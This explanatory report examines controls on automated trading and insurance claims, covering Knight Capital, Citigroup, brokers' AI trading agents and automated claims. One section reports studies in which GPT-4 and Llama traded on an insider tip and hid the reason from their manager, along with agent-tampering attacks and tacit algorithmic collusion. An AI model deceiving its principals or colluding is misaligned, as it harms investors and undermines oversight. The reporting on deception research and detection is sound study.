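A limit on the size of individual orders would have done little, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares each. Knight had controls on orders before they reached the router, but the fault arose after that point. It had no adequate check on the router's output, such as a comparison of the orders leaving it with those that had entered. A cap on prices did not apply to the 212 orders because they were received before the market opened, for the opening auction.

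The most useful control Knight lacked was an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit could have halted the router almost at once. This estimate is rough because the account also held positions from other sources and the real pace surely varied.

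Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building, but the screen did not show the account's limit or give automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Because several systems fed the account, they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

Knight's staff had also missed an earlier warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so someone who understood the first e-mail would have had nearly an hour and a half to fix the server.

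Once trading had started, Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the problem by leaving the old code active there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. The final loss of $460 million averaged about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, so the firm could have saved a great deal by disconnecting first and diagnosing the fault afterwards.

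The required reviews had not found these gaps. In its first assessment under Rule 15c3-5, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself failed. In October 2011, one of its desks had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether it could stop erroneous orders from other sources. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because a drafting error made it state that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

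### Citigroup, May 2022

Knight lacked controls at the point where the fault arose. Citigroup had many controls in the right place, and they stopped most of a mistaken order, but the part that got through coincided with a sudden fall in European share prices.

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The tool that could have prepared the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system, which accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the resulting basket of 349 orders was worth $444 billion.

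The trader then checked the size, but in a field that relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system substituted a price of −1 and multiplied it by 58 million units. The result, −58,000,000, looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value. FINRA describes it as good practice to have substitute data ready, such as the previous day's closing price. With that price, the field would have shown a figure in the hundreds of billions.

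At 08:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. The warning about the value of the whole basket, which had a soft limit of $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. It read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" and gave no amount. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

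The FCA followed the basket through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader dismissed the warnings | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
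| Still free to sell | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times the amount the trader had intended. The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, which helped limit the total. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The trader noticed the problem at 09:07 on a separate risk screen and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10. Citigroup lost $48 million.

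The hard blocks failed because they applied to each order separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, so a basket of 349 orders could total $698 billion without triggering it. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion. A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled all of it, and Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. London also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a share's average daily volume, but it covered only orders sent straight to market, not those that went through the trading algorithms. The FCA concluded that this block would have stopped every order in the basket.

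Citigroup's trading system also suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a certain percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup raised this limit from 5% to 15%, presumably to avoid halting too many ordinary orders. The new limit was sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the error, it suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

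Like the pop-up, the human monitors failed to stop the order. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them. Its staff were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the news for the cause. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. This team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

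Within two weeks Citigroup had cut the limit for a single order to $250 million, returned the price-move limit to 5%, extended the 95% volume limit to orders for its algorithms and added a $4 billion hard block for whole baskets. These changes would have stopped the $444 billion basket. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader wanted to sell, so a basket with one extra zero, worth $580 million, would pass the new basket limit. The $100 million soft block would have to catch it, which would work only if a trader read the warning.

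The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018, also faulted how Citigroup tested them. Engineers had tested each system separately without following an order from one system to the next. An end-to-end test could have exposed gaps in the controls. Even a test of the order management system alone, with the data feed switched off, might have revealed that a missing price could hide the size of a basket and remove the amount from the warning about it.

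FINRA recommends more specific tests for US brokers, such as checking that a hard block triggers and trying a large order in a share that seldom trades. It also criticizes firms for leaving some order types out of their price checks, and for looking at each control separately when a customer's orders arrive through several connections. Knight's price cap and Citigroup's limits on individual orders had similar gaps.

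### What a limit cannot judge

Every check in the worked example compares an order with information the broker's software can look up, which usually doesn't include what the client intended. If the client wants to sell 400 shares and the program buys 400 instead, the order passes because its size and price are normal. Comparing a router's output with the orders it received might have saved Knight, but it wouldn't catch this error. It only checks whether the router followed its instructions, which may be wrong.

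The software is no better at judging whether a trade suits the client. A retired client who puts most of her savings into one volatile company may be well within her credit limit. A broker can turn part of this judgement into a rule, such as a cap on the share of an account held in one company. But a holding that is reckless for one client may be trivial for another who has most of her money elsewhere, and the broker may be unable to tell from its records which case applies.

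Software can check some of the facts that determine whether a trade is lawful. It can compare an order against a list of forbidden securities, or confirm that a short seller (someone selling shares they don't own) has arranged to borrow the shares. Knight's runaway router also broke this borrowing rule and failed to mark its short sales as the law requires. A broker can build both requirements into the checks it runs before sending an order.

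Market manipulation is much harder to stop with automatic limits, because it depends on a pattern of orders and often on their purpose. A trader can place several large buy orders to make a share look popular, sell to the investors who follow, and then cancel the buy orders. Each order can satisfy every limit, and honest traders also cancel orders when the market changes. The EU therefore requires automated surveillance for manipulation, and FINRA faults brokers that do not review trades afterwards. By the time a review finds the pattern, the other investors have already bought at the inflated price.

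## Language-model agents that place trades

Individual investors can now connect a general-purpose AI model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to a brokerage account and let it place orders. The broker's automatic limits apply to these orders, but they can't detect a trade the customer didn't want. Some brokers therefore ask the customer to approve each order, while others let the agent trade without approval.

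Retail brokers have moved quickly. Inskip (2026) tested 14 US brokers for *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, a guide on a commercial comparison site, and found that seven had launched their own agent connections, all in 2026. The US head of Moomoo, one of the seven, estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could carry out about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, though he has an interest in agent trading catching on. Professionals seem to expect slower change. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts* that they think the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep traders in work for a while.

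### From an instruction to an order

Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed for linking AI applications to other systems. The customer logs in on the broker's own screen, and the broker then offers the agent a fixed set of functions. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists functions for reading balances, holdings and prices, and for simulating, placing and cancelling orders.

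One instruction suggested in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls 2% or more in a day. Suppose the share closed yesterday at $50. The agent requests the latest price, receives $48.90 and calculates a fall of 2.2%, which meets the condition. It then checks how much money is available and calls the function that places the order. It can simulate the order first to see any warnings. Other instructions, such as reading news and industry reports to pick little-known companies in the AI supply chain, leave much more of the decision to the model.

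Even the simple instruction is ambiguous. After the agent has bought once, the share is still down 2.2%, and the customer hasn't said whether it should buy again. An agent that checks every ten minutes and buys each time would make 39 purchases in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, spending $3,900 when the customer probably meant to spend $100.

Inskip's own test shows the kind of error an approver may have to catch. She told Claude that she expected an oil fund, then at $127.66, to reach $140 within two weeks, and asked it to draft an options trade. Claude chose the later of two expiry dates, partly because it gave her an extra week "for the same cost". But the extra week made the trade worse. Inskip calculated that if the fund reached $140 on the day before the earlier date, the later options would be worth about $6.30 and the earlier ones about $8.30. The broker's software would not have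 flagged the order's size or price. Inskip noticed the mistake because she knows options, but a customer who relies on an agent for that knowledge probably would not.

### Who confirms the order

Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* sorts the brokers' offers into read-only access, human approval of each order, and autonomous trading. Autonomous arrangements vary widely. Under a standing mandate, the customer approves the strategy or the limits in advance and the agent trades within them. In the least restricted arrangements, the agent can trade in the customer's main account with little besides the broker's ordinary controls to limit it.

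The table shows the seven brokers' arrangements as Inskip found them at the start of November 2026. All seven had changed their offers since the end of July, so the details may change again.

| Broker and connection | Confirmation of each order | Other limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Customer submits it on the broker's platform | No order caps documented |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | None | Cash the customer moves to a separate partition; shares and share options only |
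| TradeStation | Customer must confirm | The account's existing permissions and risk controls |
| Webull, hosted by the broker | Customer must confirm in Webull | Optional order caps and list of permitted securities |
| Webull, on the customer's computer | None | By default, $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order |
| Robinhood, built-in agent | On by default | Money in a separate account |
| Robinhood, external agent | Off by default, where available | Money in a separate account |
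| tastytrade | Software check, which the agent can complete alone | By default, $50,000 of buying power per order |
| Moomoo | Customer chooses | Agent trades in the main account |
| Public, automated strategies | None after the customer approves the strategy | No cap the customer can set; separate account optional |

Confirmation is more dependable when the broker controls it. With Interactive Brokers' standard connection, the agent can only draft an order, which waits on the broker's platform until the customer submits or rejects it. If the AI application asks for consent instead, the customer can usually turn off the prompt. Robinhood warns that an agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking.

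tastytrade requires a confirmation step before an agent can place an order, but tells customers that this is not human approval. The agent must first run a simulation, which returns a token that is valid for 60 seconds and only for that exact order. This prevents an agent from simulating an order for one share and then buying a thousand, but the same agent both requests and uses the token. The AWS design described earlier also pauses for a token, but a separate approval application holds it, so the agent can't approve its own actions.

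Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises trade approvals as "turned on by default". Inskip found that this was true of the agents built into Robinhood's app. Those agents run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Roberts (2026) in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. For agents that customers connect from outside, approvals were off by default. Someone who reads the advertisement and then connects Claude could wrongly expect to be asked to approve trades.

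Interactive Brokers makes customers qualify before an agent can trade alone. According to its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, they can either approve at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks or pass a 12-question knowledge check, which doesn't require them to have watched the agent trade. Approving ten trades gives customers useful practice but is a weak test of the agent. If 5% of its orders were bad, the chance of seeing none in ten would still be about 60%.

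The partition limits how much the agent can lose, and the agent can't borrow or sell short. Withdrawing the agent's access stops new orders, but Interactive Brokers warns that it doesn't cancel orders that are pending or partly filled, so the customer has to cancel those separately. The company also warns that linking an AI provider, including a browser-based agent, gives it full control of the account "without any controls or limits". This probably refers to agents that operate the website as the customer would. Such an agent could also click the approval button, and the partition would not restrict it.

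### What regulators have asked for

FINRA discussed agents in *GenAI*, part of its December 2025 annual oversight report. *GenAI* lists acting without human validation and approval as a risk, along with going beyond what the user intended or authorized. It also warns that reasoning over many steps can make an agent's actions hard to trace, which matters if a customer later disputes a trade. The other risks it lists are misuse of sensitive data, lack of specialist knowledge, badly designed rewards, and the general faults of generative AI, such as invented facts.

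The report suggests that firms consider:

- how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data
- where to put a person in the loop
- how to track the agent's actions and decisions
- how to restrict what the agent can do

FINRA presents these as matters that firms "may wish to consider", not as new rules. Ruppert repeated the risks in a January 2026 post, which he said created no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones. Existing rules still apply, including the duty to have a supervisory system suited to the firm's business. FINRA doesn't specify which orders a person should approve, so a broker could consider the question and decide to require approval for every trade or for none.

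Ruppert was mainly describing agents that brokers use themselves. The broker's supervisory duties are less clear when a customer brings an outside agent. Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit these agents (Finder, *Is agentic trading safe?*, 2026). In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about such arrangements and requested answers by 31 July. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended position limits, order-size limits or trade approvals, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's own obligations.

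SEC officials have shown little interest in writing detailed rules. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in a speech that the agency would hold firms accountable for the outcomes of their AI tools, but he rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new regime, according to FindKnowDo's summary, *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* that the director of the SEC's investment management division told advisers in October not to wait for regulators, because guidance may be "too limited and too late".

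The UK has also relied on existing rules so far. The FCA's Mills Review, published in July 2026, considered AI that initiates transactions and carries out decisions within agreed parameters. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports that the review did not recommend rushing to write new rules. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* describes two expected follow-ups, a review of which activities the FCA regulates, within three to six months, and a publication on good and poor practice later in the year. The publication could include more on approval, but brokers connected agents to live accounts well before it was due.

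### How well agents trade

In Alpha Arena, a contest in October and November 2025, the AI company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 of real money each. The models traded cryptocurrency derivatives for just over two weeks, and nobody approved their orders. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and a DeepSeek model about 5%. The other four, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, lost between roughly 30% and 63%. The ranking may be mostly luck, because each model had only one account, the contest was short, and borrowed money magnified every gain and loss. Still, the results show that an unsupervised agent can lose more than half its money in just over two weeks.

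*LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested more models for longer, running 21 of them for 50 days on live market data without real money. It found that a high score in general chatbot comparisons did not imply better trading. Newer models have since replaced those in both tests, so neither test shows how a current agent would perform. Still, a customer probably shouldn't choose a trading agent by its general reputation.

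Realtid's Swedish article *Småspararna lämnar över kontrollen av aktieportföljen till AI* describes research in which AI models built investment strategies. The models tended to choose a few highly valued companies that were in the news, and they did not beat passive indices. An approver who follows the same news will probably recognise these companies and find the proposal sensible. Approval can stop an order the customer didn't intend, but it does little to stop a poor strategy the customer likes.

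Hindustan Times quotes a 19-year-old investor who said his agent had turned $3,000 into $8,000 within months, helped by one options trade that returned over 500%. Individual successes like this don't establish that agents trade well. Investors whose agents lost money have less reason to talk to a newspaper, and some agents that make a few large bets will make large gains even without skill.

### False data and false explanations

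An agent can also place a bad order because someone has tampered with what it reads. *TradeTrap* (2025) tested this by replaying historical US share prices to trading agents and tampering with one part of the system at a time, such as their market information or their record of holdings. Small changes led to extreme concentration in a few shares, runaway exposure and large losses. The tests used no real money and the researchers did the tampering themselves, so the results show how badly an agent can fail but not how often customers will experience such failures.

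The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for US banks, thinks the danger is serious enough that agents should be kept out of financial accounts for now. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* quotes its warning that an attack with planted text could let a fraudster empty a bank account, and that models' resistance is "not nearly good enough". Banks also have a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents away from their customers. At a broker, an agent that can only trade can't send money directly to a thief, but a fraudster could still trick it into a losing trade.

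As with the misread hospital bill, human approval helps only if the approver sees better data than the agent used. A broker can easily show its own price beside the proposed order because it already has that price. A false news story is harder to check because the customer may find the same story elsewhere.

Sometimes the agent gives a false reason for a trade. In a 2023 simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (*Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*), GPT-4 managed a portfolio for a fictional firm that needed better results. A colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that management disapproved of trading on such tips, but in most runs it made the trade anyway and then consistently hid the real reason from its manager. The researchers had not told it to deceive anyone, but they had designed the situation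 to put it under pressure.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same scenario with a later model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and obtained further examples of concealed insider trading. They also tested a detector that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words. Across several kinds of test, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. A broker usually can't use such a detector on a customer's agent, because the model runs on the AI company's computers. These experiments don't show how often today's much newer models would trade on a tip or hide it, but they are a reason for an approver to look at what information the agent had, as well as the explanation it wrote.

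### Many small orders

A customer who approves orders one at a time can miss the overall position they create. Suppose an agent proposes ten purchases over two weeks, each worth 5% of the account and each in a different AI company. If the customer approves them all, half of the account will be in AI companies. No single request shows this total, and the customer may not remember the first purchase when approving the tenth.

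Caps on single orders have the same gap. Webull's default for agents on the customer's own computer is $10,000 per order, but 30 such orders could buy $300,000 of shares if the account had the money. The 39 purchases of $100 in the earlier example would not come near the cap. Robinhood doesn't cap orders but gives the agent a separate account, which limits it to the money the customer puts in. The 30 orders would stop once that money ran out, but the agent could spend all of it on one company's shares in a single order. Finder's *What happens to your money* lists both kinds of limit for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, where the agent has its own sub-account and the customer can also cap the size of trades.

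Even together, the two limits don't stop an agent from trading too often. Suppose it buys and sells its entire $10,000 account five times a day, and each round trip costs 0.1% because the buying price is slightly above the selling price. Even if its predictions are no worse than chance, it loses about $50 a day, or about 10% of the account in a month of 21 trading days. The position never exceeds $10,000, and each round trip costs only about $10. A limit on total daily trading would catch this.

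An approval request could show the position after the trade, the total traded that day and the share of the account invested in each industry. The broker already has most of these figures. The customer could then refuse a tenth purchase because of the previous nine. Setting daily and total limits would also require fewer approvals than asking about every order, which matters because people approve requests more carelessly as they receive more of them.

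### Agents that move together

No customer can see what other customers' agents are about to do. Foster and Sherman warn that agents trained on similar data could respond to the same signals with the same trades and increase volatility. Realtid compares this with 2007, when computer-driven investment strategies that had seemed independent moved together under pressure.

Small orders from many customers could add up to a large sale. If 300,000 agents each sold $5,000 of shares in response to the same news, the total would be $1.5 billion, slightly more than Citigroup sold by mistake in May 2022, when European shares fell by 4% within minutes. The comparison may exaggerate the danger, because Citigroup was selling on a UK holiday and the agents might spread their sales over hours. But each order could be within its limits, and each customer could have a good reason to approve it.

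It isn't clear how similar the agents' decisions would be. Finance Magnates found that nine of ten launches by brokers and platforms named Claude among the supported models, and five named ChatGPT, but these counts don't show which models customers use. Different models can also reach different decisions from the same information. In the Alpha Arena contest, all six models had the same data and instructions, yet their results ranged from a 22% gain to a loss of about 63%. Copies of one model with similar instructions are more likely to cause trouble, but Alpha Arena ran only one copy of each model, so it didn't test how similarly copies would trade.

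Agents might also learn to avoid competing with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several trading programs had private information about an asset's value. Each program used reinforcement learning to find out by trial and error which trades made money. The programs learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have by competing. In competition, each would have traded heavily on its information, the price would have quickly reflected it, and profits would have been low. The programs had no agreement, no means of communication and no instruction to collude.

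The programs arrived at this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, they could tell from the price whether a rival had traded aggressively. They learned to respond by trading aggressively themselves, which removed the rival's gain and made caution more profitable for everyone. When there was a lot of random trading, the cause was closer to a shared mistake. An aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, and a program that had lost money this way stopped trying it. Because all the programs learned in the same flawed way, they all became too cautious, which happened to benefit them all.

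These were simple learning programs with a great deal of simulated practice, whereas a language model that follows a customer's instructions doesn't normally learn from each trade. The study is therefore stronger evidence that collusion can arise without a plan than that it will arise among retail agents. If it did arise among them, approving orders one at a time would not prevent it, because each cautious order would look prudent. The resulting less accurate prices would harm other investors.

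Regulators would also struggle to apply the usual tests for manipulation. Hall (2026), in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, points out that securities law often assumes an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. A customer who approved one cautious order never decided to collude. A broker could at least compare orders from all its customers' agents and slow those orders when too many agents are trading in the same direction, but only an exchange or a regulator can see patterns across several brokers.

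### Paying for mistakes

According to Finder, an OpenAI employee built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". In February 2026, within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on the social network X and instead sent its entire holdings, worth about a quarter of a million dollars by the bot's own account. A rule that held any payment above, say, 1% of the holdings would have stopped the transfer, even if nobody understood why the bot had proposed it.

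Lobstar Wilde had no brokerage account, but brokerage customers may not get their money back either if their agent makes a bad trade. Finder compared the disclosures of five trading platforms and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The US fund that protects brokerage customers covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not losses from trades the customer didn't intend.

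Researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two other organizations have proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, a way to compensate such losses. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how it would work. For a task such as writing a report, the customer's fee would be held in escrow until someone has verified the work. For a task that gives the agent access to the customer's money, the agent's provider would also have to put up collateral. An underwriter could then charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer if the agent failed.

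Suppose a customer asks an agent to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars for a $20 fee, and the agent loses the money on an unauthorized bet. Escrow returns the $20, but the $10,000 has to come from the collateral or the underwriter, so the researchers consider underwriting essential for this kind of task.

The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be the main difficulty. If the agent loses the whole $10,000 once in 1,000 jobs, the underwriter needs a premium of at least $10 a job, or $100 if the true rate is one in 100. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an underwriter would have to see the same agent complete about 3,000 jobs without a failure. By then the provider may have replaced the model, and the count would have to start again.

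The scheme also needs a clear definition of failure. It is easy to check whether $10,000 was converted into the right number of Canadian dollars, but much harder to decide whether an agent failed when it bought a share that later fell, because good investors buy such shares too. An underwriter that paid for every loss would be insuring customers against market falls, which would give them a reason to let their agents gamble. The underwriter would probably cover only trades outside the customer's instructions, so someone would still have to decide what an instruction like "every time the price falls 2%" meant.

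Agents that fail at the same time would be another problem for an underwriter. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that the premiums from many successful jobs pay for a few failures. If thousands of customers use the same model and it misreads an announcement, their claims arrive on the same day, and the underwriter may not have the money to pay them.

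## Automatic approval and payment of insurance claims

Insurance claims arrive slowly enough for a person to read each one, but reading a small claim can cost more than occasionally paying one by mistake. Insurers therefore have a reason to let software approve small claims and have their staff review large or doubtful ones.

### Spoiled food in Australia

When a storm cuts off the electricity, food spoils and many customers claim for it on their home contents insurance while the insurer's staff are busy with more complex claims. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system of seven AI agents that has handled these claims in Australia since July 2025. In its example, an imaginary customer, Laura, loses AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour power cut and claims online.

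A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent oversees data security. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoiled in severe weather, and the weather agent looks for a weather event that matches her claim. The fraud agent checks for signs of fraud, and the payout agent calculates the amount. Finally, the audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay.

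The agents finish in under five minutes, but the whole claim still takes between a few hours and a day, so most of the remaining time is probably spent waiting for the employee. Allianz reports that processing and settlement time for these claims, which have a threshold of AUD 500, has fallen by 80%. It doesn't report how many of the payments were wrong.

Allianz's accounts differ on what the employee decides. In one, payout decisions are "never automated". Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* mentions only that the system escalates potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. If employees reviewed only those cases, they could prevent wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments.

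### Pet insurance in Germany

Allianz lets software process some pet insurance claims in Germany without human involvement. The company says it processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and that customers with simple claims received their money within a few hours.

The customer uploads a document such as a vet's invoice, and text recognition software extracts the details. AI models then check the main fields, such as the invoice date and policy number, and compare them with the policy. If the system is uncertain, it sends the case to a person. Allianz says it explains in its privacy notices when software may handle a case alone, which matters because EU law restricts some fully automated decisions.

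Allianz doesn't state a maximum for automatic payment in Germany. If there is none, the software could misread a €90 invoice as €900 with high confidence and pay it, because the date and policy number would still be correct.

### Where to set the threshold

A review is worthwhile when the loss it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost. Suppose a review costs $40, 3% of claims are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of those. (These numbers are invented.) Reviewing a claim for L dollars then saves 0.03 × 0.8 × L, or 2.4% of the claim, so the break-even point is

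$40 / 0.024 ≈ $1,667

Reviewing a $1,000 claim saves $24 on average and loses the insurer $16. Reviewing a $5,000 claim saves $120 and gains it $80.

The calculation assumes that the insurer owed nothing on a wrong claim. But many wrong claims are probably genuine losses with an inflated amount. If the insurer owed three quarters of the typical wrong claim, a review would save only a quarter as much, and the break-even point would rise to about $6,700.

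Agents can also make reviews cheaper, which lowers the threshold. At the same error and catch rates, reviewing Laura's AUD 250 claim would save AUD 6 on average. If an employee costs AUD 60 an hour, that pays for a six-minute review, which may be enough when the agents have already gathered the facts. But an employee who reads only the audit agent's summary would probably catch fewer errors. At a catch rate of 20%, the saving would pay for 90 seconds.

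### When claimants learn the threshold

The calculation also assumes that the threshold doesn't affect what people claim. Customers can work out the threshold by comparing which amounts the insurer pays within minutes, and a repair shop that handles hundreds of claims can do so on its own.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a year between $1,000 and $1,667. They average $1,400, and 300 are wrong. Reviewing a claim would save about $34 on average and cost $40, so the insurer is right to pay these claims automatically. Then 500 people who have learned the threshold submit false claims for $1,600 each. Now 800 of 10,500 claims are wrong, or 7.6%, and a review would save about $93 on average, so the insurer loses money by keeping the old threshold instead of reviewing these claims.

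The insurer could lower the limit for automatic approval to $1,000, but dishonest claimants could then ask for $950. Each reduction leaves them less to gain but sends more honest claims to review. The problem is smaller for spoiled food claims, because a false one can succeed only after a real storm and pays a few hundred dollars.

The insurer could also review a random sample of claims below the threshold. If it reviews 10% of them and catches 80% of the false ones it reviews, a false $1,600 claim has an 8% chance of being caught. Someone who cares only about money will still find the claim worthwhile unless getting caught costs them more than $18,400, for example through prosecution or lost cover. Reviewing half the claims lowers that amount to $2,400, but the reviews cost five times as much.

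Light random checks would deter few determined fraudsters, but they can show whether the share of wrong claims is rising. A chart of claims by amount costs almost nothing and can show an unusual cluster just below the threshold for automatic approval. Some of these claims may be harmless. A customer with a $1,700 loss might claim only $1,650 to get the money the same day, which saves the insurer $50.

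### Fabricated photographs and documents

A claimant can now use an image generator to make a photograph of spoiled food or a cracked phone, and a language model to write a matching invoice. An insurer that looks for photographs reused from earlier claims won't catch a newly generated one, because no earlier copy exists.

Fabrication can raise the share of false claims and make each one harder to catch. These changes move the break-even threshold in opposite directions. If the share of wrong claims doubles to 6% and the catch rate halves to 40%, the threshold stays at $1,667, but the average loss that gets past the reviewer on a $2,000 claim rises from $12 to $72. An insurer that recalculated only its threshold would miss this increase.

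Evidence that the claimant doesn't control is harder to fake. Allianz's weather agent is useful for this reason, if its data come from an independent source. But a storm in Adelaide doesn't prove that Laura's street lost power. The electricity company's records could show whether it did, though nothing is likely to prove what was in her fridge. For a vet's bill, the insurer can ask the practice whether it treated the animal, or pay the practice directly so that a forged invoice earns the claimant nothing.

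### Split claims and small overpayments

A claimant can also avoid review by splitting one loss into several claims. Suppose a customer has a $3,000 loss and the policy has a $250 excess, the amount the customer bears on each claim. A single claim would pay $2,750 but would go to a reviewer. Two claims for $1,500 would pay $2,500 in total, which is $250 less, but both would be approved automatically.

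The insurer can add up claims by household and event before it applies the threshold, much as a broker can limit a customer's total position as well as each order. Honest customers may also send several claims after one storm, so a high total justifies a review but not, by itself, a refusal. The insurer can't tell from its own totals whether a customer has also claimed for the same loss from another insurer.

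The insurer's software can also repeat a small mistake across many claims. Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year, and 2% of them are for a type of vet's bill on which the software counts the tax twice. If it overpays each of these claims by $60, the error costs $120,000 a year, but no single payment looks unusual. Customers also have less reason to report an overpayment than an underpayment.

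Sampling review can find the double-tax error fairly quickly, provided the reviewer notices it. If an employee checks 100 random claims a month against the original invoices, the chance that none of them has the error is about 13% after one month and under 2% after two. With 20 claims a month, the chance after one month is 67%.

In Australia, Allianz uses dashboards to compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes and detect deviations early. The comparison can reveal a change in how often claims handlers disagree with the system. It would not reveal an error that the handlers also accept, because the payment would match the AI's output, but a separate check of the original records could.

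### Honest claimants under suspicion

Even a fairly accurate fraud score can delay mostly honest claimants. Suppose 300 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the score flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 240 fraudulent claims and 485 honest ones, so about two thirds of the delayed claims are honest.

These customers may wait weeks for money that others receive the same day, and because the insurer hasn't refused their claims, they have no decision to appeal. If the score relies on something like a customer's address, it can also delay the same people every time they claim.

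Counting the harm of waiting raises the claim size at which review becomes worthwhile. If the delay and trouble of a review harm each honest claimant by the equivalent of $20, the break-even point in the earlier example rises from $1,667 to $2,475. The insurer pays for the reviewer, but the customer bears most of the harm from the delay, so an insurer that counts only its own costs will review too many small claims.

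A deadline would limit this harm. The insurer could pay a small flagged claim after, say, five days unless a reviewer has found a specific problem. This reverses the usual advice to block an action when no approver answers, but wrongly paying $300 may do less damage than leaving a family without it. Fraudsters could exploit the deadline after a storm, when reviewers are busiest, so it would suit only small claims.

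### What US insurance commissioners ask of insurers

US states regulate insurers, and their commissioners work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which each state can choose to adopt. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*, the bulletin clarifies that existing insurance laws apply to AI and sets out expectations for governance, documentation, testing and oversight of outside suppliers. Roughly half the states had adopted it by autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

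The bulletin creates no new substantive law, as the software vendor Lumenova AI (2026) points out, and insurers can show compliance by other means. But the NAIC holds that existing laws apply whether a person, an algorithm or a supplier makes the decision. An insurer therefore can't excuse an unlawful refusal by blaming its software supplier. Some states also restrict automated denials of health insurance.

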